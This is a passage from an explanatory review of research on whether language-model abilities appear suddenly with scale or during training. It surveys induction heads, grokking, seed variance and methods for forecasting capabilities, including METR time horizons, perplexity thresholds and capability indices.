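In *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* (2024), Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues tested this on 22 tasks with GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon models. According to Berti and colleagues, models given no examples to learn from did little better than guessing on all but two tasks. The exceptions were a test of knowledge about Hinduism, which depends on memory, and a test of grammar with nonsense words, which depends on familiarity with language. Lu and colleagues conclude that in-context learning, together with memory and knowledge of language, explains the supposed emergent abilities.

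Many chatbots can do such tasks without examples, but this may be because instruction tuning (supervised fine-tuning on instructions) teaches a model to use an instruction in much the same way as it uses examples. *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025) compared instruction-tuned models with base models and reached the related conclusion that larger models are better at drawing on what their pretraining data contained.

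The results show that a tester can make an ability appear or vanish by changing the prompt, even when the weights and the scoring rule stay the same. They don't refute Wei and colleagues, whose definition of a few-shot ability already includes the examples in the prompt. Given these results, researchers would need to explain only why in-context learning improves with size, rather than each surprising ability separately. Whether that improvement is sudden is a separate question.

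The experiments also cannot settle what later models can do. Berti and colleagues question how far they apply to systems trained by reinforcement learning to write out long workings. These models can often solve difficult mathematics problems without any examples. But developers changed the training as well as the size, so this success does not show that reasoning appears suddenly as models grow.

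Some techniques also have model-size thresholds. Wei and colleagues found that asking a model to write out its reasoning helped only above about 100 billion parameters, and gave smaller models no benefit or even made them worse. They reported that instruction tuning similarly seemed at first to require 68 billion parameters. Another team soon made it work in a model with 11 billion, and OpenAI then used human feedback to train a model with 1.3 billion whose answers people preferred to those of much larger models. Such thresholds can reflect how well researchers know how to use a technique.

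### Newer experiments

Recent researchers have looked for sudden gains that the scoring rule can't explain, and the simplest examples come from theory. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) studies an artificial retrieval task that a transformer can solve at a given level of difficulty only if it has a minimum number of layers. A model with one layer too few fails under any scoring rule. This shows that some thresholds are real, but few everyday abilities are likely to have such a strict requirement, and developers of large models increase the number of layers only in modest steps.

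Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found a threshold in ordinary pretraining, reported in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*. They invented 320,000 people, each with a birth date, birthplace, university, subject and employer, and mixed short biographies of them into a large collection of web pages. They then trained models with between 14 million and 410 million parameters on 32 billion tokens of the mixture. Small models remembered almost none of the biographies, but past a certain size, accuracy rose quickly to more than 60%. That size was smaller when biographies made up a larger share of the text. The change also appeared in the loss, which is continuous, so exact-match scoring did not cause it.

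Their explanation is that a model has limited capacity, and training fills it with whatever lowers the overall loss most. Suppose a model already uses M units of capacity for web text. One more unit for web text lowers the loss by 8/M, which shrinks as M grows because the most useful patterns are stored first. One unit for biographies always lowers the loss by 0.1. Web text is therefore the better use of the first 80 units, and the model stores no biographies until those are full. Every further unit then goes to biographies. If all the biographies fit in 40 units, a model with a capacity of 80 stores none of them and one with 120 stores them all. Doubling the share of biographies in the training data would raise their value to 0.2 per unit and halve the threshold to 40.

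More training barely helped a model below the threshold. In one run, a model with 70 million parameters was trained on each biography about 3,000 times and still memorised almost nothing. Gu and colleagues saw similar changes when they replaced the biographies with exercises on the slope of a line, so the effect is not limited to memorised facts.

This is probably the best evidence of a real jump with size. It also shows that a sudden jump can be predictable, whereas Wei and colleagues had linked suddenness with unpredictability. The theory predicts how the threshold depends on model size and the mixture of data, and the experiments support this. The largest model in the size comparison was tiny by current standards, but the team found a matching effect in models with up to 6.9 billion parameters when they varied the share of biographies.

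Zhao and colleagues propose that both sides are partly right. In their account, any single training run either acquires a skill or fails to, even under a continuous measure, but the chance of success can rise smoothly with model size. A jump on a graph with one model at each size would then be partly due to luck.

Berti and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Sun and Wang that found no sharp transitions on any of 12 benchmarks. The study analysed 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 on six harder ones, all from a public leaderboard. Scores changed continuously with model size, sometimes in waves, and the gains became unreliable above about 7 billion parameters on the easier benchmarks and 84 billion on the harder ones.

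This is useful to someone choosing among published models, because it shows that size alone does not mark a point where an ability suddenly appears. It is weaker evidence about any one family of models, because if ten families each jumped at a different size, their average would still rise gradually. The models on the leaderboard also differ in age, data and fine-tuning, which blurs the effect of size.

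Averages can also make improvement look more sudden than it is. Berti and colleagues describe how scores on easy and hard questions can move in opposite directions as models grow. If accuracy on the easy half of a test rises from 40% to 50% while accuracy on the hard half falls from 10% to 0%, the total stays at 25% and hides both changes. Once both halves improve, the total starts to rise, which looks like a breakthrough.

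*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. It recommends continuous measures for checking whether a jump is robust, but leaves open which jumps in behaviour reflect a change in a model's internal mechanisms. Few researchers have looked for such changes in the cases that started the debate. Wei and colleagues' catalogue eventually listed 137 emergent abilities, and Berti and colleagues report that most of them have not been tested for internal changes.

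## Abrupt changes inside a single training run

A graph of test scores against model size compares different networks, so it can't show what happened inside any one of them. If researchers save checkpoints of a single network often enough during training, they can find when an ability appears and compare the network just before and just after. These experiments provide the best evidence that some jumps are changes in the model and not only in its score.

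### Attention heads and the patterns they learn

Many of these experiments concern attention, the operation that brings information from earlier tokens into the prediction of the next one. Each attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. At every position, a head divides a total weight of 1 among that position and the earlier ones, then combines information from them in those proportions. These weights are called the head's attention pattern. A head may spread its weight almost evenly over a sentence early in training and later put nearly all of it on one word.

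Given the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", a model can predict "sat" using two attention heads in different layers. At each position, the first head attends to the previous token, so the position of "sat" carries a record that "cat" preceded it. At the final "cat", the second head, in a later layer, attends to positions with that record and raises the probability of the token there. Researchers call this second head an induction head. It works for any pair of tokens, including random pairs that never occurred together in the training data. An ordinary model with a single layer cannot do this, because the second head needs the first one's output.

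### The bump in the loss curve

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. The difference was less than 0.15 at first, rose to roughly 0.4 between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and stayed there in models of very different sizes. A difference of 0.4 means that the models gave the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability they gave the correct 50th token, on a geometric average.

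Induction heads formed in the same period, and the overall loss curve showed a small bump. This is unusual, because the curve averages over so many tokens that most new skills leave no visible trace on it. On the opening of the first Harry Potter novel, the models' predictions changed as a copying mechanism would change them. The models became much better at completing "Dursleys", a name that had already appeared. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

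Two things that happen together may have a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues intervened. In one experiment, they altered the architecture so that each position's key could include the previous token's key. This change does the first head's job. With it, one-layer models acquired an ability they otherwise never develop, and deeper models acquired it earlier. In another experiment, they removed heads from small trained models and found that almost all the in-context learning in attention-only models came from induction heads.

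For their largest models, they had only correlations, based on about 15 checkpoints per run. Later researchers have mostly confirmed the connection in simpler networks. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), small transformers had to pick the right label from examples in the context. They first learned to guess between the two labels in those examples, and the loss then fell suddenly to almost zero as induction heads formed. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a minimal model with 19 adjustable quantities, three of which make up an induction head. Training only those three produced a very similar drop in loss, slightly sooner.

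### The same model from ten starting points

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Vatsal Baherwani and colleagues at New York University looked for such changes in ordinary language models. They used Pythia, a family of open models published with checkpoints saved throughout training. The models they studied had 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, and each size came in ten versions that started from different random weights. Each version had 154 checkpoints, most of them 1,000 training steps apart.

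Baherwani and colleagues used four simple tasks: copying a string, completing a word that had appeared earlier, continuing a numbered list, and choosing the correct one of two names. For example, the model should continue "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They dated the start of each ability to the first checkpoint at which the model gave the correct token the highest probability.

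They also tracked the probability itself, which, in the runs they show, stayed very low for a long time and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. Since probability is a continuous measure, an all-or-nothing scoring rule cannot have caused the jump. The timing varied considerably with the starting weights, but larger models learned earlier on average. All ten versions of the two largest models learned to copy the string, while some of the smaller ones never did.

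To find out what had changed, Baherwani and colleagues ran the same prompt through the checkpoints on either side of the leap. They inserted one head's attention pattern from the later checkpoint into the earlier one and recorded how much the probability of the right token rose. They repeated this for every head, then inserted the patterns of the 16 most effective heads together. The earlier checkpoint could then do most of what the later one did, even though its weights were unchanged. In the copying task, one of these heads had gone from a nearly uniform pattern to attending to the previous token, and another had learned to attend to the token to be copied. In the task with names, a head had moved most of its attention from "John" to "Mary".

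This is stronger evidence than a coincidence in time, because the intervention changed only the patterns. But it also made the task easier, since a pattern that singles out the right earlier token nearly gives away the answer. The researchers also chose the 16 heads by their effect on that same prompt. The result suggests that the rest of the network could already use the right pattern before the heads had learned it.

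A model can also improve abruptly on one prompt without doing so on the whole task. Baherwani and colleagues found that different prompts for the same task became solvable at different training steps, even though the 410-million-parameter models used many of the same heads for them. The score on a test with hundreds of prompts would therefore rise more gradually than performance on any single prompt.

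### Learning where to look

Ordinary language has no single correct attention pattern, so the team also built a task that has one. In this linear-map experiment, a model reads 16 random bits and has to produce 16 new ones. Each new bit depends on three of the original bits, whose positions stay fixed throughout training. The new bit is 1 if an odd number of the three are 1, and 0 otherwise. For example, if the three bits are 1, 0 and 1, the new bit is 0.

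The arithmetic is easy once the model uses the right three of the 16 bits, but a model that uses only two of them does no better than guessing, because the third is equally likely to reverse the answer or leave it unchanged. There are 560 possible sets of three bits, and the model receives little guidance until it has nearly found the right one.

The loss had long flat stretches that ended in sharp drops. Each drop came when the model learned the rule for one output bit. During one drop that the researchers examined closely, two attention heads went from attending nearly uniformly to attending to the correct positions between steps 2,500 and 3,000. The order in which the model learned the bits depended on the random seed. When the researchers pushed the attention towards the correct positions from the start, the flat stretches disappeared and the model learned almost at once.

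Rules that depended on half of the 16 bits were much harder. There are 12,870 ways to choose eight positions, and a model made almost no progress on such a rule in 10,000 steps. With the same push, it succeeded in under 1,000 steps. Adding more heads also helped, perhaps because each explores possible patterns separately. This may explain why larger models acquire such abilities earlier.

### Two groups of runs behind one average

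Zhao and colleagues claim that each run either acquires a skill or fails to, based on experiments with many seeds. In one, they trained 200 small transformers at each of several sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the results formed two separate groups, with some runs having learned a method that worked on longer numbers and the others having failed.

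An average over such runs can be far from the score of any one of them. Suppose that three runs out of ten score 90% and the other seven score 0%, for an average of 27%. If six out of ten score 90% at the next model size, the average doubles to 54%, while the most common score jumps from 0% to 90%. Someone who trained one model at each size might well see that jump, although only the chance of success had changed.

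Zhao and colleagues also scored each answer by the highest loss on any of its tokens, a continuous measure, and still found two groups. They did find a true minimum size. One-layer models of any width failed on the longer numbers, and successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers. But most runs succeeded only at larger sizes, so a graph based on single runs would put the threshold too high.

Training a large language model 80 times would cost too much, so for a more realistic test they made 80 versions of a trained Qwen model with 500 million parameters, each with new random weights in its last attention layer and output layer. They then trained each version further on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions from MMLU. When the questions made up 5% of the mixture, most versions scored close to zero. At 10%, the versions split into a low-scoring group and a higher-scoring one,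 and above 20% every version scored about 25% or better, which is the level expected from guessing. The models in the low group did not give a valid answer at all, so the split mainly reflects whether a model had relearned the answer format and is little evidence of what it knew.

In a grammar experiment, models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted two rules, the correct one and a superficial one based on word order. Three-layer models were inconsistent and scored around 70% on sentences where the two rules gave different answers. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they consistently applied the wrong rule.

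The random seed seems to affect exactly when a skill appears, and whether a small model learns it at all, more than the general order in which skills appear. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) compared four families of models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, and recorded when each model reached a fixed accuracy on a set of skills. The order was similar across 45 pairs of models, with a correlation of 0.81, and a composite skill usually came after its components. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites a 2025 study in which abilities generally appeared at similar stages in repeated training runs, although a few runs differed substantially.

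### Grokking

Another kind of jump comes long after a network has apparently finished learning. In 2022, researchers reported that small networks could answer every training example correctly while failing on new ones, then suddenly succeed on the new ones after much more training. They called this "grokking".

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add pairs of numbers from 0 to 112. Sums above 112 wrap around to start again from 0, as hours do on a clock, so 100 plus 20 is 7. The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The model soon got all of these right, but did badly on the rest until about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%.

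Nanda and colleagues then worked out from the weights how the trained network did it. The network converts each number into an angle on a circle, so that adding two numbers becomes turning through one angle and then the other. A full turn takes care of the wrapping. For numbers a and b, each possible answer c gets a score based on

cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

This reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. The number k sets how many times the numbers 0 to 112 go around the circle. If k were 1, the number next to the right answer would score 0.998, which is hard to tell from 1. The network instead combines five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the number just above it about −2.

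To check this account, the researchers removed everything except these five components from the output, and the loss fell by 70%. Removing any one of the five made the network much worse. They could now look for the same components in earlier checkpoints, which revealed three phases:

| Epochs | What happens inside the network | Accuracy on new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | It memorises the training pairs | Low |
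| 1,400 to 9,400 | The rotation method gradually forms | Still low |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | The memorised answers fade | Rises to nearly 100% |

Weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, drives the last two phases, because the rotation method works with smaller weights than memorisation does. The test score jumped only in the third phase, when the rotation method was already in place. The internal measures had been improving for thousands of epochs by then, but the researchers could not use them to predict when the jump would come.

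The network grokked only with weight decay or a similar constraint, and with enough training data its performance on old and new pairs improved together. Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, therefore looked for hidden progress in models that saw each example at most once. On six of ten tasks, including binary addition, the loss barely moved at first as computing power increased, then dropped sharply.

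Naidu and colleagues used simple statistical tests to look for intermediate results inside the models. One such result is the carry, the 1 that passes to the next column. Models began to represent it for some digits while the loss was still flat. When they erased the carry from a successful model, its loss rose from less than a billionth to about 0.03, while erasing a random component of the same kind made almost no difference. This shows that the finished model used the carry, but not that the early traces of it caused the later drop in loss. Many of the early features had weakened again in models trained with the most computing power.

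### What the word "sudden" describes

These results show that a model's answers can improve abruptly while the mechanism behind them develops slowly. The Windows on Theory post describes the same pattern in a model learning to tell whether a few chosen bits contain an odd number of 1s, a rule much like the one in the linear-map experiment. The error falls abruptly, but the weights on the relevant bits grow more gradually.

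How sudden a change looks also depends on how often researchers measure the model. Gradient descent usually moves each weight only slightly at each step, so a change that looks instantaneous between distant checkpoints may look gradual when measured more often. The Pythia models were trained on about 300 billion tokens over 143,000 steps, with neighbouring checkpoints about 1,000 steps, or 2 billion tokens, apart. At that spacing, an ability that developed steadily over a billion tokens would seem to appear all at once.

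The chapter on emergence in the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats emergence as a statement about a chosen quantity in a chosen series of models, not as an explanation. It distinguishes apparent jumps caused by the metric from the formation of a new mechanism. Induction heads are a new mechanism, even if they take a billion tokens to form. They are also an example of the internal reorganisation that Krakauer and colleagues want to see before calling an ability emergent.

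### How many jumps can make a smooth curve

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, work out how the abrupt gains in the quantization model could add up to a smooth scaling law. They call the separate units of knowledge or skill quanta, and assume that training acquires the most frequently useful ones first. If the usefulness of the k-th unit is proportional to

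1 / k^(α + 1)

for some positive constant α, then the loss that remains after n units is approximately proportional to 1 / n^α. This is a power law, the kind of smooth curve that researchers observe.

A small example with α = 1 shows how this works. Suppose that lacking the first skill adds 1 to the loss, lacking the second adds 1/4, lacking the third adds 1/9, and so on:

| Skills learned | Drop in loss from the latest skill | Loss still to remove |
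|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.645 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.395 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.221 |
| 8 | 0.016 | 0.118 |
| 16 | 0.004 | 0.061 |

Each skill is learned all at once, yet each doubling of the number of skills removes roughly half of the remaining loss. By the sixteenth skill, the individual drops in loss are too small to see. Only a very common skill would visibly change the total loss, which fits the visible bump from induction heads. For the Pythia models, Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of about 0.083, so doubling a model's size lowers the loss by only about 6%.

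Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks, some much more common than others. Networks learned each subtask abruptly, while the average loss fell smoothly. This shows that the mechanism can work, but they had built the separate skills into the data. On real text, the loss on most tokens improved at several model sizes instead of dropping at one. They suggest that most tokens draw on several skills. They also accept that learning may be gradual, and that some of the sharp drops could be noise, since they had only one run per size. Baherwani and colleagues later found that one of the proposed skills, continuing a numbered list, did appear abruptly during training.

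*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) offers a similar theory in which networks learn the units gradually and in parallel. Many gradual improvements also add up to a smooth curve, so the shape of the total can't show which theory is right, and researchers have to examine its components separately.

In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) track the training loss on each example separately and calculate how much of each change comes from the weights moving in a particular direction. They then group examples whose curves change at similar times. In a 9-million-parameter model learning to add three-digit numbers, grouping by ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions but did not isolate carrying, since no group contained more than about half carries. With their method, one group was 97% carries.

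In a 40-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, the method picked out grammatical constructions, such as a noun phrase that renames the noun before it. Many of these groups changed sharply along one direction while their ordinary loss curves stayed smooth. Kangaslahti and colleagues date a breakthrough to the point where a curve accelerates most. Every curve has such a point, so their formula can show that a change came late but not that it was abrupt. The evidence that it was abrupt is the shape of the curves.

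### From small models to large ones

The best-understood cases are also the simplest. Nanda and colleagues explained how a one-layer network performs one task, after a great deal of manual work. The Pythia models that Baherwani and colleagues studied all have fewer than a billion parameters, and the tasks require predicting only the next token. The method that Kangaslahti and colleagues use becomes resource-intensive as models grow, partly because it needs frequent checkpoints.

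Repeating the Pythia experiment on a large model would be slow. Training ten versions of Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model from different seeds, for example, would take about 470 days on the cluster that trained the original, even without post-training. Replacing the last layers of a finished model, as Zhao and colleagues did, takes much less compute, but it shows only how a model relearns something that the rest of its weights may already support.

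Harder abilities may also develop differently. Writing a working program, for instance, probably draws on many skills. If a network learns each skill abruptly but at a different time, its programs could still improve gradually. If one skill is essential and the network learns it last, its programs could go from useless to working almost at once.

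## Whether developers can predict what a model will be able to do

A developer planning a months-long training run would like to know in advance whether the finished model will write working programs or only useless ones. Comparing the result with a forecast made beforehand is a better way to measure how surprising it was than relying on what people say afterward. The comparison also has to account for what the forecaster knew, because staff at an AI company see results that outsiders don't.

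When a model's ability surprises people, either they failed to predict it or the model already had it and nobody had tested for it.

### From small training runs to large ones

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* explained in 2022 that developers could forecast a large model's loss well, but not its particular abilities. OpenAI tried to forecast both for GPT-4, according to its 2023 technical report. The company predicted the model's final loss accurately from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. It also predicted GPT-4's success on most of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from runs that used at most a thousandth.

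For the programming forecast, OpenAI fitted a curve to the negative logarithm of the success rate. If a small model solves a problem in 10% of its attempts, this quantity is about 2.3. If every tenfold increase in computing power then halves it, the success rate rises from 10% to 32%, 56% and 75%. The method works only if small models sometimes succeed, because the negative logarithm of zero is infinite. OpenAI therefore left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were close for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one.

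The GPT-4 Technical Report describes a trend that would have misled a forecaster. In a task called hindsight neglect, a model has to judge whether a bet was sensible given the odds, regardless of how it turned out. Models had been getting worse at this as they got larger, but GPT-4 got it right.

Most tests don't offer such a convenient curve, so researchers often go through the loss instead. Berti and colleagues list a method of this kind called FLP. In outline, it works like this:

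1. Train several small models with different amounts of computing power and fit a curve to their losses.
2. Extend the curve to the planned model to get its expected loss.
3. Fit a second curve that relates loss to the score on the test.
4. Read off the score at the expected loss.

The third step is the weakest. Du and colleagues found that scores on some exams start to rise only once the loss falls below a threshold. In such cases, if none of the small models has reached the threshold, the second curve is flat and developers can't use it to predict where the rise will start. Even beyond the threshold, a small error in the predicted loss can cause a large error in the predicted score. If accuracy rises by 2 percentage points for every 0.01 that the loss falls, a loss forecast that is off by 0.02 puts the predicted score off by 4 points.

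### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast

Schaeffer and colleagues had argued that scoring rules create many apparent jumps in ability. In their 2024 paper *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, they studied five families of models on twelve multiple-choice tests. The probability a model assigned to the right answer closely tracked the computing power used to train it, but this relationship weakened as they converted the probability into a test score.

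It weakened because a multiple-choice score compares the right answer with a few particular wrong ones. Suppose three models of increasing size answer a question with four options. Each model assigns some probability to the four options and the rest to other tokens.

| Model | Right option | Strongest wrong option | Each of the other two | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 | Correct |
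| Medium | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.03 | Wrong |
| Large | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | Correct |

The probability of the right option rises predictably, by exactly 0.10 with each increase in model size. But the medium model has also learned to favor a plausible wrong answer, so it gets the question wrong. To forecast the result, a developer would also need to know how the probability of every wrong option changes with size. Those probabilities can rise and then fall, as larger models first pick up a common misconception and still larger ones learn to reject it.

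A developer can avoid much of this by forecasting the probability the model assigns to the right answer instead of its score, but the developer still won't know how often the model will be right.

### Fine-tuning as an early warning

If small models all score at the level of guessing, developers need another sign of progress. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell and colleagues (2024) found one by training small models directly on the task. This fine-tuning lets weaker models score better than guessing, and more fine-tuning data extends the effect to even weaker models.

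Suppose models fine-tuned on 10,000 examples begin to beat chance once their pretraining loss is below 2.6, while those fine-tuned on 1,000 examples need a loss below 2.5, and those fine-tuned on 100 need one below 2.4. Every tenfold cut in the data lowers the threshold by 0.1. A prompt has room for about ten examples, so a model that only reads examples should begin to succeed at a loss of about 2.3, even if nobody has yet trained a model that good. The curve that Snell and colleagues actually fitted, which they call an emergence law, is less regular than this invented example.

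Researchers could predict the point of emergence for models with up to four times the computing power of those they had tested, though only in some cases. This is progress, because the usual methods give no prediction for this problem, but a fourfold increase is small. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's programming results covered a thousandfold increase, but on problems that small models could sometimes solve.

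Snell and colleagues don't know why the method works. Fine-tuning may speed up a change that further pretraining would have caused anyway, or it may bring out an ability that the small model already had.

### Abilities that nobody had looked for

Snell and colleagues' uncertainty matters because a frozen model can surprise people long after its release. For example, a large model solved some problems better when asked to write out its reasoning, and a tester could have discovered this on the day the model was finished.

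Because a trained model's weights are fixed, researchers can test whether an unexpected ability is new or was already present in an earlier model but unnoticed. They can give the previous checkpoint the same prompt, tools and number of attempts. If it succeeds too, the ability is not new. If it fails, the ability is probably new, although a better prompt might still bring it out in the old model. If the old model succeeds only after fine-tuning, the result is harder to interpret, because the fine-tuning may have taught it the skill.

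Mathematics at OpenAI is an example of an ability that developers were testing for and still did not foresee. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes that staff had been testing their models on open problems for more than a year, and that when they moved to a stronger model, it began to produce groundbreaking results one after another.

### One scale for many tests

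A test that is hard for this year's models may be too easy for next year's, and then developers can't use its scores to extend a trend. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, deals with this by estimating the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each test on a single scale. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes how the research group Epoch AI applied this method to language models. Not every model has to take every test, as long as there is enough overlap between the tests that different models take.

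In its simplest form, the expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

where C is the model's ability, D is the difficulty of the test, and s sets how steeply scores rise. With s = 0.1 and a test of difficulty 160, a model with an ability of 150 should score 27%, one at 160 should score 50% and one at 170 should score 73%. A forecaster extends the trend in C to a future date and reads off the expected score on any test whose difficulty is known.

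The trend in C can change. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before. Extending the older trend from that date would have predicted little more than half of the growth over the next two years. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which were trained in a new way that older results did not reflect. In a related analysis, Epoch AI cautions that the measures on which it found faster growth are mostly in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, so progress in other abilities may not have sped up as much.

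A single scale also can't predict scores on tests that don't yet exist. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that nobody had yet built tests hard enough to challenge the models of 2027, and that progress on one test is a poor guide to progress on another. In 2013 a forecaster might have estimated speech-recognition scores for 2015 but could not have known that reading comprehension would improve rapidly after 2016.

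### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes people with relevant expertise. A model that succeeds at 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks has a horizon of one hour. It may still fail at many tasks that take a person ten minutes.

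In March 2025 the best public model had a horizon of about an hour, and over the previous six years the horizon had doubled about every seven months. Among recent models it had doubled faster, about every four months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives this four-month figure for the original chart. The forecast for November 2026, 20 months after March 2025, is about 7 hours if the horizon doubles every seven months and 32 hours if it doubles every four.

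Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models now reach up to 27 hours, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The faster forecast was therefore close, and the slower one was too low by a factor of almost four. The comparison is rough because METR added new and harder tasks after the forecasts were made. But the choice of which years to extrapolate affected the forecast far more than any detail of the method.

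The measurements are also becoming less precise. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as 12 hours, with a plausible range from 5 to 66. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, that range covers more than a year of progress. Few test tasks are long enough that the best models fail them, and new ones are expensive to make. Having two people each attempt 50 tasks of 32 hours, just to establish how long the tasks take, requires 3,200 hours of skilled work.

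A bigger problem is that the horizon may not predict performance on other work very well. According to Newsroom America, METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the company's agents succeeded at 23% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in March and 46% in October. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for serving models.

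In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that extrapolations of METR's chart exceed OpenAI's and Google's own in-house figures by factors of 33 and 41. This is a strong objection to reading the horizon as the length of any job that an AI system can take over. It is a weaker objection to the trend itself. METR's tasks mostly have answers that a program can check, while work inside a company is messier, so a forecast can be right about the tasks even if it is wrong about company work.

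### Perplexity as a yardstick

Pachocki proposes tracking log-perplexity, a more basic measure than any set of tasks. It is the average loss per token on text that the model did not see in training, and perplexity is e raised to that power. OpenAI measures log-perplexity on a sample of its own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, a perplexity of about 2.7, so its predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among 2.7 equally likely tokens.

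Pachocki matches OpenAI's models to the abilities that came with them. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make good use of written-out reasoning. The run of mathematical results began at about 0.76. He expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but writes that he doesn't know what they will be and that OpenAI may not be testing for them. He wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measures, and not to pass them until they can better understand and monitor their models.

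Developers can estimate when a model will reach that range more easily than what it will do there, though the estimated date depends on which trend they assume. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. The company's best unreleased model had a log-perplexity of 0.732 in November. Its successors would enter the range in about two and a half months at the new rate, compared with almost a year and a half at the old one.

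In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the data but doubts that perplexity explains as much as Pachocki suggests. Log-perplexity differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although post-training had greatly improved the models. Mathematical ability and perplexity both improved over time, so their correlation does not show that one produced the other. He quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted where on the scale each ability would fall. Pachocki concedes that the thresholds were not clear in advance, and that written-out reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity.

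Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He agrees that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but objects that it leaves out reinforcement learning. A Chinese news report on his article, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives the figures. The scores are on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index.

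| Model | Log-perplexity | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

The first three models have almost the same log-perplexity but differ by 22 points on the index. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower, so a limit based on perplexity alone would have stopped the weaker model first. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had almost the same pretraining loss, but their index scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

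Kaplan also argues that a developer could easily make its model's loss look worse to stay within a limit, and that limits on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Those are objections to using perplexity to set limits. The table is the serious problem for forecasters, because it shows that someone who knew a model's loss exactly could still misjudge its abilities by more than a generation of models. Kaplan would add measures taken after training, including a capability index, and keep the loss as an early warning.

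### Forecasts from outside the company

Outsiders also lack developers' internal data unless they are given access. METR had such access when it investigated Anthropic's models and, in November 2026, estimated how fast they were improving. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the main finding that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with the research.

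In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz compares this with earlier expectations. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial speed-up. These forecasts were probably too low, though METR's figure also includes acceleration from causes other than AI. Six weeks before the report, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times.

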